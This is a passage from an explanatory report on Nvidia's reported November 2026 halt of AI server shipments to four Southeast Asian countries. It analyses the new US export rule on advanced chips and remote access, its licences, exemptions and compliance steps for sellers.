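# Nvidia's November 2026 halt of AI server shipments to Southeast Asia

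## What Nvidia stopped, and the rule behind it

On 26 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips many AI developers use to train and run their models, had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers containing those chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A week earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new US export rule, had come into force. It requires a government licence for advanced AI chips going to those four countries and Brazil, and a separate licence for chips anywhere in the world that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

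The Financial Times cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters summarised the article the same day in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). According to that summary, Dell and Supermicro, two American companies that build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nvidia declined to comment to the Financial Times, and Dell and Supermicro did not respond, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Reuters asked all three companies for comment outside business hours and got no immediate reply. Reuters and TechSpot both retell the Financial Times article without adding sources, and neither quotes a buyer describing the message from Dell or Supermicro.

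Nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary. The Financial Times' sources said that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the new controls, and that the length of the halt depended on this work. The scope of the halt is also uncertain. Reuters described servers containing Nvidia's chips, while TechSpot described a narrower class, machines built around Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. The November rule exempts buyers headquartered in the US from the licence requirement for the five countries if the seller files certain reports, but neither outlet says whether Nvidia kept shipping to these buyers. Neither lists Brazil among the places where shipments stopped.

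The halt appears not to have been publicly confirmed, denied or lifted by early December, though it is recent and the situation may have changed without much coverage. On 28 November, The Star's *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (2026) still said export-control concerns were weighing on the company's business in China and Southeast Asia. Some had hoped that the reinstatement of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 23 November would loosen enforcement, but the Financial Times' sources saw little sign that Nvidia would hold back from implementing the new rules.

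### From the chip to the customer

Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the silicon. A packager then mounts the silicon with its connections and tests the result. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro combine the packaged chips with memory, networking and cooling, and sell the finished machines.

Many of the buyers in Southeast Asia are AI cloud providers, which buy servers and rent out computing time to customers who may be in another country. The data centre often belongs to a separate company, which charges the cloud provider for floor space, electricity and cooling and may not own any chips. Some companies fill two or three of these roles, which makes it harder to work out who needs a licence for what.

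The halt reportedly came from Nvidia and took effect at the server makers, one step down the supply chain. Neither Reuters nor TechSpot explains what power Nvidia has over machines that Dell or Supermicro has built and sold. That power is presumably commercial, because a server maker that shipped against Nvidia's wishes would risk its future supply of chips. The server makers also have their own legal reasons for caution, since the licence requirements apply to whoever sends the goods.

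### Exports, reexports and rented computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, distinguishes exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport takes a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user or a new use within the same foreign country. Shipping a server from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia is a reexport. If the Malaysian buyer later passes the server to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. US export controls apply to such a server even if it has never been in the United States, because the foreign direct product rule treats certain goods made abroad with American technology as American for export control purposes. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in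 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November rule keeps the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing chips.

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction or set of transactions. BIS may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The November rule therefore does not ban shipments to Malaysia or Singapore. A halt on every order would go further than the rule, at least for buyers that qualify for the American exemption and any that could get a licence.

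Diversion means moving a controlled product to a buyer or country for which BIS did not authorise it. A clear example is a server sold to a Singaporean company and then smuggled into China. American concern about diversion predates the halt. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, has come under scrutiny for possible diversion of AI chips to China. BIS says it singled out the five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

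BIS wants to keep the chips from the countries in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on the list, and for export-control purposes it includes Hong Kong. The rule names Macau separately because the China entry doesn't cover it. The rule goes by where a company's headquarters are, so a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in Beijing counts as a Chinese company wherever it takes delivery. Such a subsidiary already needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips before November 2026.

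Renting the chips did not require a licence. For seventeen years, BIS did not treat remote access, which means using chips over a network without taking possession of them, as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to BIS regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It also held that letting foreigners use a program hosted on an American server was not an export, so long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

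A Chinese company could thus rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that it would have needed a licence to buy for the same building. The November rule requires a licence for the chips depending on how the data centre will use them, but does not declare the rental itself to be an export. Wiley therefore reads the old position as surviving in part, in a materially narrower form. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which fairly describes its purpose, but cloud companies had built businesses on the earlier opinions.

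### Four years of chip controls

The controls on China's access to AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making semiconductors. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which recounts these restrictions, is one of two documents that BIS released on 17 October 2023 to reinforce them. BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

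In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of certain AI models (the numbers learned in training that in effect make up the model). Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but did not settle what the replacement would be. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in that period which parts still applied, because some of them had written earlier BIS guidance into law.

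The November rule formally rescinds most of it, so fewer countries are legally subject to a licence requirement. The rule removes a worldwide requirement that BIS had said it would ignore and never enforced. It restores the earlier requirements for countries that the United States groups by national-security, missile and arms-embargo concerns, and adds five new countries. In practice, companies expect BIS to enforce the requirement for Malaysia, so it matters more to server makers than the worldwide one did.

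### What the November rule contains

The rule makes four main changes.

- Exporters need a licence, the country licence, to send covered chips (advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them) to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with the exemption for companies with American headquarters.
- They need another, the data-centre licence, if they know that covered chips will go into a data centre, wherever it is, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies based in Group D:5 or Macau.
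- Foundries and packagers lose some of the ways in which they could show that a customer's chip is not a restricted AI chip.
- The AI Diffusion Rule goes, including its controls on model weights.

The Secretary of Commerce can add to the list of five countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods.

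BIS gives a military reason for all this. It argues that computing power on this scale can train and run models that support the development of weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation, and that the danger is the same whether the user owns the machines or rents them.

The provisions on foundries have had less attention than the two licences. They tighten BIS's rule of 16 January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which addressed the problem that a foundry works to a customer's drawings and may not know what the finished chip is for. When a foundry or packager handles an advanced logic chip for a designer without "approved" or "authorized" status, it must presume that the chip is a restricted one, designed or marketed for data centres. It can overcome that presumption only in certain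 specified ways.

The November rule closes some of those routes, depending on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says this affects designers in destinations subject to a licence requirement for advanced AI chips. The same rule creates that requirement for Singapore and Malaysia, so a small design firm in either country now seems to be affected.

On 17 November the Electronic Times, a Seoul newspaper, reported that Washington had sharply restricted what the chip industry calls a fast track (Lee Hyung-doo, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Chip manufacturers had used this route to process orders quickly, through approved packagers, for design companies in third countries. Lee says the restriction is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies set up elsewhere, and reports fears that it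 will harm Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers. The restriction probably has little to do with Nvidia's halt, which concerns finished servers containing Nvidia's own chips.

The rule hardly uses the term "artificial intelligence". BIS instead writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore just a restricted AI chip, and the phrase implies nothing about how intelligent any system is.

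The rule's authorship is also odd. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. BIS nonetheless issued the rule under its own name and receives the comments on it, so exporters also have to take questions about the text to BIS. The press release does not explain why other parts of the government drafted the rule.

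### Dates and deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The Federal Register publishes the rule, which takes effect the same day |
| 26 November 2026 | The Financial Times reports the halt |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| About 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that already served companies based in Group D:5 or Macau |

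BIS's press release is dated Sunday, 15 November, but both law firms give the date as the 16th. The rule took effect soon after it was filed, which is typical of an interim final rule. Such a rule binds companies immediately and invites comments afterwards. Morrison Foerster urges clients to consider commenting, and BIS can amend the rule in response, but companies must comply in the meantime.

The rule has a 30-day savings clause for shipments already en route, so a server at sea on 19 November could still arrive lawfully without a new licence if it met the clause's conditions. Machines still in a warehouse that day would not ordinarily qualify, and such orders are presumably among those that Dell and Supermicro told customers would not ship.

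The February date falls 90 days after 19 November. By then, a data centre that was supplying significant computing power to companies from Group D:5 or Macau before the rule came out must have a licence to continue, or "face future export restrictions". As the rule is worded, having applied is not enough, so the time BIS takes to process each application matters. A week into the 90 days, an executive at one cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply, according to TechSpot.

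## The licence for five countries, and how Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro apply it

Whether a company needs the country licence depends on where the machine is going. A company that sends covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs one even if the buyer is a university with no Chinese customers, unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for American companies. So after 19 November, server makers needed a licence from BIS before they could lawfully ship most orders from Southeast Asian companies. Nvidia's reported instruction went beyond the law only if it also stopped machines meant for American companies or machines already in transit.

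### Which machines need the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security placed the requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1) of the Export Administration Regulations, its export control rules. The requirement covers exports and reexports to the five countries and transfers within each of them, so it can also apply when a local owner resells a server.

Morrison Foerster lists the covered goods by export classification code. Code 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them. Many servers fall under other codes because of their encryption functions, and these codes take the suffix .z when the server contains a restricted chip, as in 5A002.z and 5A992.z. Related software and technology also need a licence. The list comes from the firm's account of the data-centre licence, but the firm describes the goods under both licences as "covered advanced computing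 items", so both presumably cover the same or nearly the same goods.

The performance threshold is lower than some news reports suggest. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used. Since October 2023, code 3A090 has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. Nvidia's later flagship chips are several times faster. A server maker needs the same licence to deliver an A100 server in Jakarta as to deliver one with Nvidia's newest chips. If Nvidia halted only servers with its most advanced chips, as TechSpot's account implies, some servers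 outside the halt would still need a licence.

### Who applies, and how BIS decides

The company that sends the goods must make sure there is a licence. Dell is responsible if it exports a server from Texas, and Supermicro is responsible if it reexports one from Taiwan. Under BIS's general rules, only a person in the United States can apply for an export licence, but either the American or the foreign party to a sale can apply for a reexport licence. A Malaysian cloud provider could therefore probably apply for a licence for its own servers if they come from Taiwan, although it would need the server maker's help with the technical details.

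The licence requirement affects Nvidia less directly. Nvidia does not need a country licence to sell chips to a server maker in Taiwan, because Taiwan is not one of the five countries. But the regulations also forbid anyone to sell, forward or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation is about to occur. If Nvidia knows that a server maker intends to deliver to Malaysia without a licence, it may break the law by supplying the chips. Nvidia's hold over finished servers may therefore have a legal basis as well as a commercial one.

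BIS promises to review applications for the data-centre licence case by case. Its introduction to the rule sets out no standard for reviewing applications for the country licence. For some controls, BIS announces a presumption of approval or denial, so applicants know roughly what to expect. Under case-by-case review, applicants have to guess the outcome, as do any banks or data-centre builders waiting on the decision.

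The November rule amends ten parts of the federal export regulations, but not part 750, which governs how BIS processes applications. Under part 750, BIS consults other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, and applications must be decided or escalated to the president within 90 days. That period can be paused while BIS waits for information from the applicant. A server maker that applied on the day the rule took effect could therefore wait until mid-February 2027 or later without BIS missing a deadline.

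### Why BIS chose these five countries

BIS's only stated reason for choosing these countries is the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in the background section. "Higher-than-normal" implies a comparison with other countries, which BIS could in principle publish. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) attributes the determination to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

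No such comparison has appeared. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence. Nor did BIS estimate how much licences would help beyond what better enforcement of the existing controls would achieve. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet, but the criticism is fair.

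Outsiders can guess why some of the countries were chosen. Singapore is a regional centre for technology distribution and data centres, and Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, is based there, though BIS does not name it as a cause of the rule. Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics and logistics industries, and many machines pass through them. Bureaucracy Times notes that none of this shows that a country tolerates unlawful diversion.

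Brazil is the hardest choice to explain. It is a large market with a growing number of data centres, and it is far from the trade routes in most accounts of smuggling to China. BIS may have unpublished evidence. It may also have expected Chinese companies to look for computing power in Brazil once Southeast Asia became difficult, though nothing in its introduction supports that guess. BIS did not need to list Brazil to control renting, since the data-centre licence applies everywhere. Listing the country adds a check on every non-American buyer, including those with no foreign customers.

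BIS writes that the Commerce Department "will consider" the threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, which leaves them discretionary. Its introduction does not define tolerating evasion. A lower standing in the export-control system could affect trade well beyond AI chips, because BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods can go there without an individual licence. The threat of new licence requirements on advanced chips matters less to the five countries, which already have one, than to their neighbours. A buyer who moves a project from Malaysia to an unlisted country has no assurance that the country will stay off the list.

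A July 2025 directive from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) introduced a permit for advanced AI chips leaving or passing through the country. The ministry's category codes, such as 4U090 and 5A002.u, closely follow the American ones, and anyone who makes a false declaration or evades the permit risks enforcement under Malaysia's strategic trade law. BIS later listed Malaysia anyway. It has not explained whether it thought the permit ineffective or merely insufficient, so the other four governments have no clear idea what would get them removed.

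### The exemption for American companies

A seller does not need a country licence if the chips are going to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States. Morrison Foerster describes this company more exactly as the "ultimate consignee" or the "end user". In export law, the ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the goods, not a freight company that handles them on the way. The end user is the party abroad that receives and finally uses them.

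The exemption requires reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies file them monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Both descriptions fit an American cloud company that ships its own servers abroad. But if Dell ships the servers to that company's site in Malaysia, Dell would have to report under Morrison Foerster's description. A server maker with many American customers would then need a system to collect the information every month.

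Some orders are hard to classify. Suppose a Malaysian company buys servers and rents all of them to an American cloud company. The Malaysian company is the ultimate consignee, and it doesn't qualify for the exemption. The American tenant uses the servers but never receives them, so it probably isn't the end user in the usual legal sense. On that reading, the order needs a licence, but it would be exempt if the tenant had bought the same servers for the same building. American companies that rent capacity in the region therefore have a reason to own the servers instead.

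The test is where a company has its headquarters, not who owns it, so a company run from California with Chinese owners is harder to judge than its address suggests. The exemption also applies only to the country licence, so an American cloud company that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies still needs the data-centre licence, in Malaysia or anywhere else.

### Goods already on the way

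The saving clause for goods in transit is conditional and lasts 30 days, ending on 19 December 2026 if the period runs from publication. BIS's saving clauses usually protect goods that were already aboard a carrier, or on a dock awaiting loading, under an actual order.

The 90-day period to get the new licences is for data centres that already served Chinese companies. A server maker with an undelivered order for Malaysia got no such period. CyberScoop misread this and reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days.

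The short notice probably explains much of the halt. The companies had three days to read the 132-page rule and find out which of their orders it affected. BIS had used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without first publishing a draft for comment. Lawyers had expected a rule on remote access, and Wiley calls this one "long-awaited", but Morrison Foerster writes that some of its provisions were not generally anticipated.

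The Financial Times reported on orders that Nvidia would not allow to be shipped, so the machines had apparently not yet left. Nobody has reported that Nvidia or a server maker turned back machines already at sea.

### How a seller would check an order

Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro have not published the procedure they use under the November rule, so the steps below are inferred from what each licence depends on.

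| What the seller has to find out | Where the answer is likely to be | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who the buyer is, and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Company registers, ownership charts, a signed statement from the buyer | The American exemption, and the older licence for Chinese companies |
| Where the machines will go | The delivery address and the data-centre contract | The country licence |
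| Who will use the computing power, and how much | The buyer's customer list and rental contracts | The data-centre licence |
| Whether the machines will stay where they are | Installation records, contract terms on resale and removal | The risk of diversion, and the need for another licence if they move |

No single company in the supply chain has all these answers. Nvidia knows which server maker bought its chips and may know the intended customer. The server maker knows the buyer, and the buyer knows its tenants. A tenant may be a subsidiary whose name doesn't reveal its parent company, or may resell computing time to its own customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" that extends to indirect ownership and control. To meet that standard, a server maker has to ask the buyer for information about its tenants,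 which the tenants may regard as a trade secret.

An earlier rule gives some idea of what BIS may require. In January 2026, BIS set terms for licences to send certain AI chips to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must list their remote end users from eight places, including China, Macau, Russia and Iran. The list must also include companies located elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the eight. BIS has not announced the same requirement for the country licence, but a cloud provider that wants to prepare could reasonably start with such a list.

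The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed until 10 January 2027 a separate rule that extends certain restrictions to affiliates of companies on American restricted-party lists. Unless BIS postpones it again, sellers will then have to check for a listed owner as well as a Chinese headquarters. Many of the stopped orders could still be waiting for a licence at that point.

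Once it has the answers, the seller can ship under the exemption, apply for one or both licences, or refuse the order. It must then keep the evidence, generally for five years. The November rule amends the regulations on reporting, licence applications and recordkeeping, so a company's existing forms may not be enough.

### Three orders

The three orders that follow are invented, but each is of a common kind.

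Suppose an American cloud company orders servers for a site in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Its Malaysian subsidiary will own the servers, and a local company owns the building. The seller traces the subsidiary to a parent headquartered in Seattle. Malaysia is one of the five countries, but the order is exempt because the subsidiary is the ultimate consignee and its ultimate parent is American. The building's owner provides space and electricity and does not receive the servers, so its nationality should make no difference. The seller still has to ask whether the site will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If it won't, the seller can ship the servers, include them in its monthly report and keep the ownership records.

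This order could have gone ahead on 19 November without BIS's permission, though the seller may have needed a few days to confirm the ownership and arrange the reporting.

A Malaysian AI cloud provider orders the same servers for a data centre in the same district. The provider has Malaysian owners and serves local banks, hospitals and government offices. The seller finds no Chinese parent or tenant, so the sale needs the country licence but not the data-centre licence. Having such customers may help the application, but nobody can ship until BIS approves it. The application would presumably describe the customers, the site and the measures to stop anyone from reselling or moving the servers. If the provider later took on a large Chinese tenant, it would also have to get a data-centre licence, even though the servers had arrived lawfully.

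The Malaysian government cannot waive this requirement, because the seller has to obey American law whatever Malaysia agrees to. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere. The condition he described would allow American companies to export chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States, whereas the country licence deals with chips coming into Malaysia. Anwar's distinction between American and other companies happens to resemble the exemption, but his refusal does not help the local provider.

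A Singaporean-owned provider in Singapore might order servers for a data centre where it rents space on its machines to several customers, including the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The seller needs a country licence whoever the customers are, because the provider isn't American. The seller must also find out how much computing power the Chinese tenant will get. If it is above 12 million TPP, the threshold for "significant" computing power, the order also needs a data-centre licence. Below that, the country licence is enough, although an honest seller would mention the tenant in its application, and BIS might refuse the licence for that reason.

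The data-centre licence does not apply if the tenant runs commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products an online shop shows a customer, but the seller would still need a country licence. If the provider won't identify the tenant, the seller should refuse the order. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller cannot avoid it by deliberately not asking.

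### Why Nvidia would stop every order

The Malaysian provider's order shows why Nvidia would not confine a halt to doubtful buyers. The country licence applies to doubtful and innocuous buyers alike, so a server maker has to hold orders from both until BIS grants licences. For companies that are not American, the law requires a general halt, so no theory about Nvidia's motives is needed to explain one.

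The press reports do not establish whether the halt covered exempt buyers, such as the American company in Johor. According to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, the server makers told "buyers in the four South-east Asian countries" that their orders would not ship. Taken literally, that phrase includes the local subsidiary of an American company. But the summary is a brief account of what unnamed people told another newspaper, and it may omit exceptions that Nvidia made.

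If it did cover them, the most likely reason is practical. Nvidia would have to sort the orders by where each buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and the server makers hold much of that information. The companies would also have to agree on who files the monthly reports. Stopping everything takes one instruction, and the exempt orders can be released as the checks are finished. The Financial Times' sources said the length of the halt depended on the compliance work, which fits this explanation.

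Nvidia also had reasons to be more careful than the rule requires. Its chief executive had resigned and returned within the month after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and US officials were looking into the company's sales to Megaspeed. A caption in CyberScoop's article also mentions a Justice Department antitrust investigation of Nvidia. In that position, delaying lawful orders by a few weeks could have seemed less harmful than having a single server turn up in China. None of the companies has given this as a reason, and the timing alone can't show that it was one.

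If the halt is a matter of paperwork, American companies should start to receive machines within weeks, well before local providers that have ordered the same models. If Nvidia is mainly worried about further scandal, it might hold back American orders too, or keep refusing some local buyers after BIS has licensed them. By early December, no public evidence showed which was happening. The paperwork explanation is better supported for now, because the Financial Times' sources gave it.

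The data-centre licence explains the halt less well than the country licence does. It applies equally to data centres in Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore, so a halt meant to satisfy it would cover suspicious orders everywhere. The reported halt applied by country, and all four countries it covered are on the list for the country licence.

Brazil is on that list too, so it is odd that the report does not mention it. Server makers could ship there only with a licence, under the American exemption or under the saving clause. Orders from Brazilian companies must have stopped as well, unless somebody broke the rule or got a licence very quickly. Perhaps Nvidia gave a separate instruction for Brazil that the Financial Times' sources did not know about or did not mention, or perhaps there were too few Brazilian orders for anyone to notice. Either explanation is more plausible than Nvidia deciding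 to treat Brazil more leniently, for which the rule gives no basis.

### What the companies and BIS have said since 19 November

Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro appear to have made no public statement about licences, either to confirm that they have applied or to tell customers how long to expect to wait. Reuters named Dell and Supermicro as examples of Nvidia's manufacturing partners, so other server makers probably received the same instruction, but they don't seem to have commented either.

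BIS appears to have published no guidance on the country licence beyond the rule itself, and no company has announced receiving such a licence. The press release of 15 November directs readers to the rule's text and the agency's website. The rule lists two officials companies can contact, one for general questions and one for technical questions about AI and computers.

The complaint that nobody knew how to apply comes from one cloud executive who spoke to the Financial Times. *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, paraphrases the remark, but it relies on the same article as TechSpot and so doesn't corroborate TechSpot's account. The remark is good evidence of how one experienced buyer saw the situation a week after the rule took effect, but it doesn't establish that BIS had refused to answer questions or that every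 company was equally unsure how to apply.

The executive's difficulty is more likely to be knowing what to attach to the application form. The form itself exists, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long had an online system for licence applications and puts the average time to complete its standard form at 29.7 minutes. But a cloud provider also needs to know how far down its list of customers it has to look, what proof of ownership BIS will accept, and whether a promise not to serve Chinese companies is enough. BIS may be slow to answer these policy questions because other parts of the government wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, who had never before seen a BIS rule written by anyone else.

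## The licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies

BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 allowed a Chinese company to rent Nvidia's chips in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, though it would have needed one to buy them. By 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had called remote access to powerful chips a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import them. The data-centre licence requirement, which applies worldwide, closes most of this gap.

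### The older requirement for sales

The licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies outside China dates from 17 November 2023. For the most powerful class of chips, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved this requirement into the same section as its new worldwide licence. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the new rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

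In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on Sunday, 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the older licence requirement still applied because it predated the rule that BIS was not enforcing. The question had become more confused earlier that month, as Rosenbaum and Levitt explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the non-enforcement announcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the finding probably had little practical effect.

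BIS did not say in the guidance that Chinese companies needed permission to rent. It did add a paragraph stating that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using or servicing their chips. That paragraph became important in November, when BIS made claims about the legality of earlier deployments.

### How section 744.24 works

The new requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to a significant volume of computing power. The requirement also applies when the data centre will give that access to a company from any other country in Group D:5.

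Whether a seller breaks the rule depends on its knowledge at the time of the transaction. Dell does not break the rule by shipping servers to a Japanese operator with no Chinese tenants, even if the operator takes one on a year later. But Dell could not ship servers to a building that a Beijing company had publicly reserved and then claim not to know who the tenant was.

Access may be "direct or indirect", and the computing power may go "to or for" the Chinese company. A plain rental is direct access. A Singapore reseller that rents a thousand chips and sublets them to a company in Shenzhen presumably provides indirect access. A software company that runs its own AI model on rented chips and sells the answers to customers in Shanghai is harder to classify. The computing is done for those customers, in a sense, but they cannot choose what the chips do. Calling that access to computing power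 would stretch the phrase, though BIS could argue that "for" covers it.

As Morrison Foerster describe it, the requirement applies to the whole data centre. Suppose a Frankfurt operator has 20,000 chips and rents 1,000 of the latest models to a Chinese company, enough to pass the threshold. The next server shipped to that building would need a licence even if the operator bought it for a German bank. An operator with one large Chinese tenant therefore risks delays for its other customers.

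The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant across them. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 300 Nvidia H100 chips at each of three sites, in Tokyo, Osaka and Seoul. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, which is under the limit of 12 million. If the sites are linked, together they supply about 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence.

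Large cloud providers routinely connect most of their sites, so the definition could cover a provider's facilities across a region. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest. That would reduce the efficiency that makes a shared cloud cheap to run.

A licence can also become necessary after the chips have arrived, because a new use or user counts as an in-country transfer even if the chips don't move. If the Frankfurt operator lawfully bought its chips in 2025 for European customers, renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in 2027 would be a transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data centre's owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get the licence, even if they took no part in the original sale.

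Foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts are usually exempt from US export controls under the *de minimis* rule. BIS has also removed this exemption where anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use, according to Morrison Foerster. Putting an American chip into a foreign-built server does not change the chip's status.

The licence requirement appears not to apply to data centres in the United States. A sale from Dell to a data centre in Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and BIS describes the control as applying to "overseas" data centres. A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States therefore seems to be unaffected by section 744.24, although other restrictions may apply to it.

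### How BIS will review applications, and what is exempt

BIS says it will review applications case by case, which is less strict than its policy on sales. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) made it possible in January to export some chips to China, but kept a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese companies elsewhere. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor could therefore expect a refusal if it tried to buy servers, while BIS would review a Malaysian operator's application to rent it the same servers case by case.

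The rules differ because a tenant does not possess the machines. An operator can cut off the tenant's access within minutes if BIS withdraws permission or the tenant misuses them, which is impossible once a server has reached a warehouse in Shenzhen. But BIS has not explained what would persuade it to approve an application, and it could review applications "case by case" and still refuse nearly all of them.

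Commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products or videos, are exempt. BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat" as training and running advanced AI models. The exemption matters commercially because recommenders are among the largest uses of AI chips at Chinese internet companies.

The exemption is also difficult to police, because the same chips can rank videos and train language models. An operator that rents out whole machines generally doesn't see what runs on them, though power use and network traffic give clues. It would probably have to rely on a promise in the contract, backed by a right to inspect. Mixed use is also a problem. If a tenant rents 1,000 H100s and uses half for recommendations, the other half supply about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the threshold, so the operator needs a licence only if the exempt half counts too.

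### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS set out the current definition of TPP in the October 2023 chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In full, the formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist mostly of such steps. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed printed on a specification sheet. Many chips can work with several bit lengths, and the one that gives the highest TPP counts.

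Specification sheets often show a second, higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers because they are zero. TPP uses the lower "dense" speed. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

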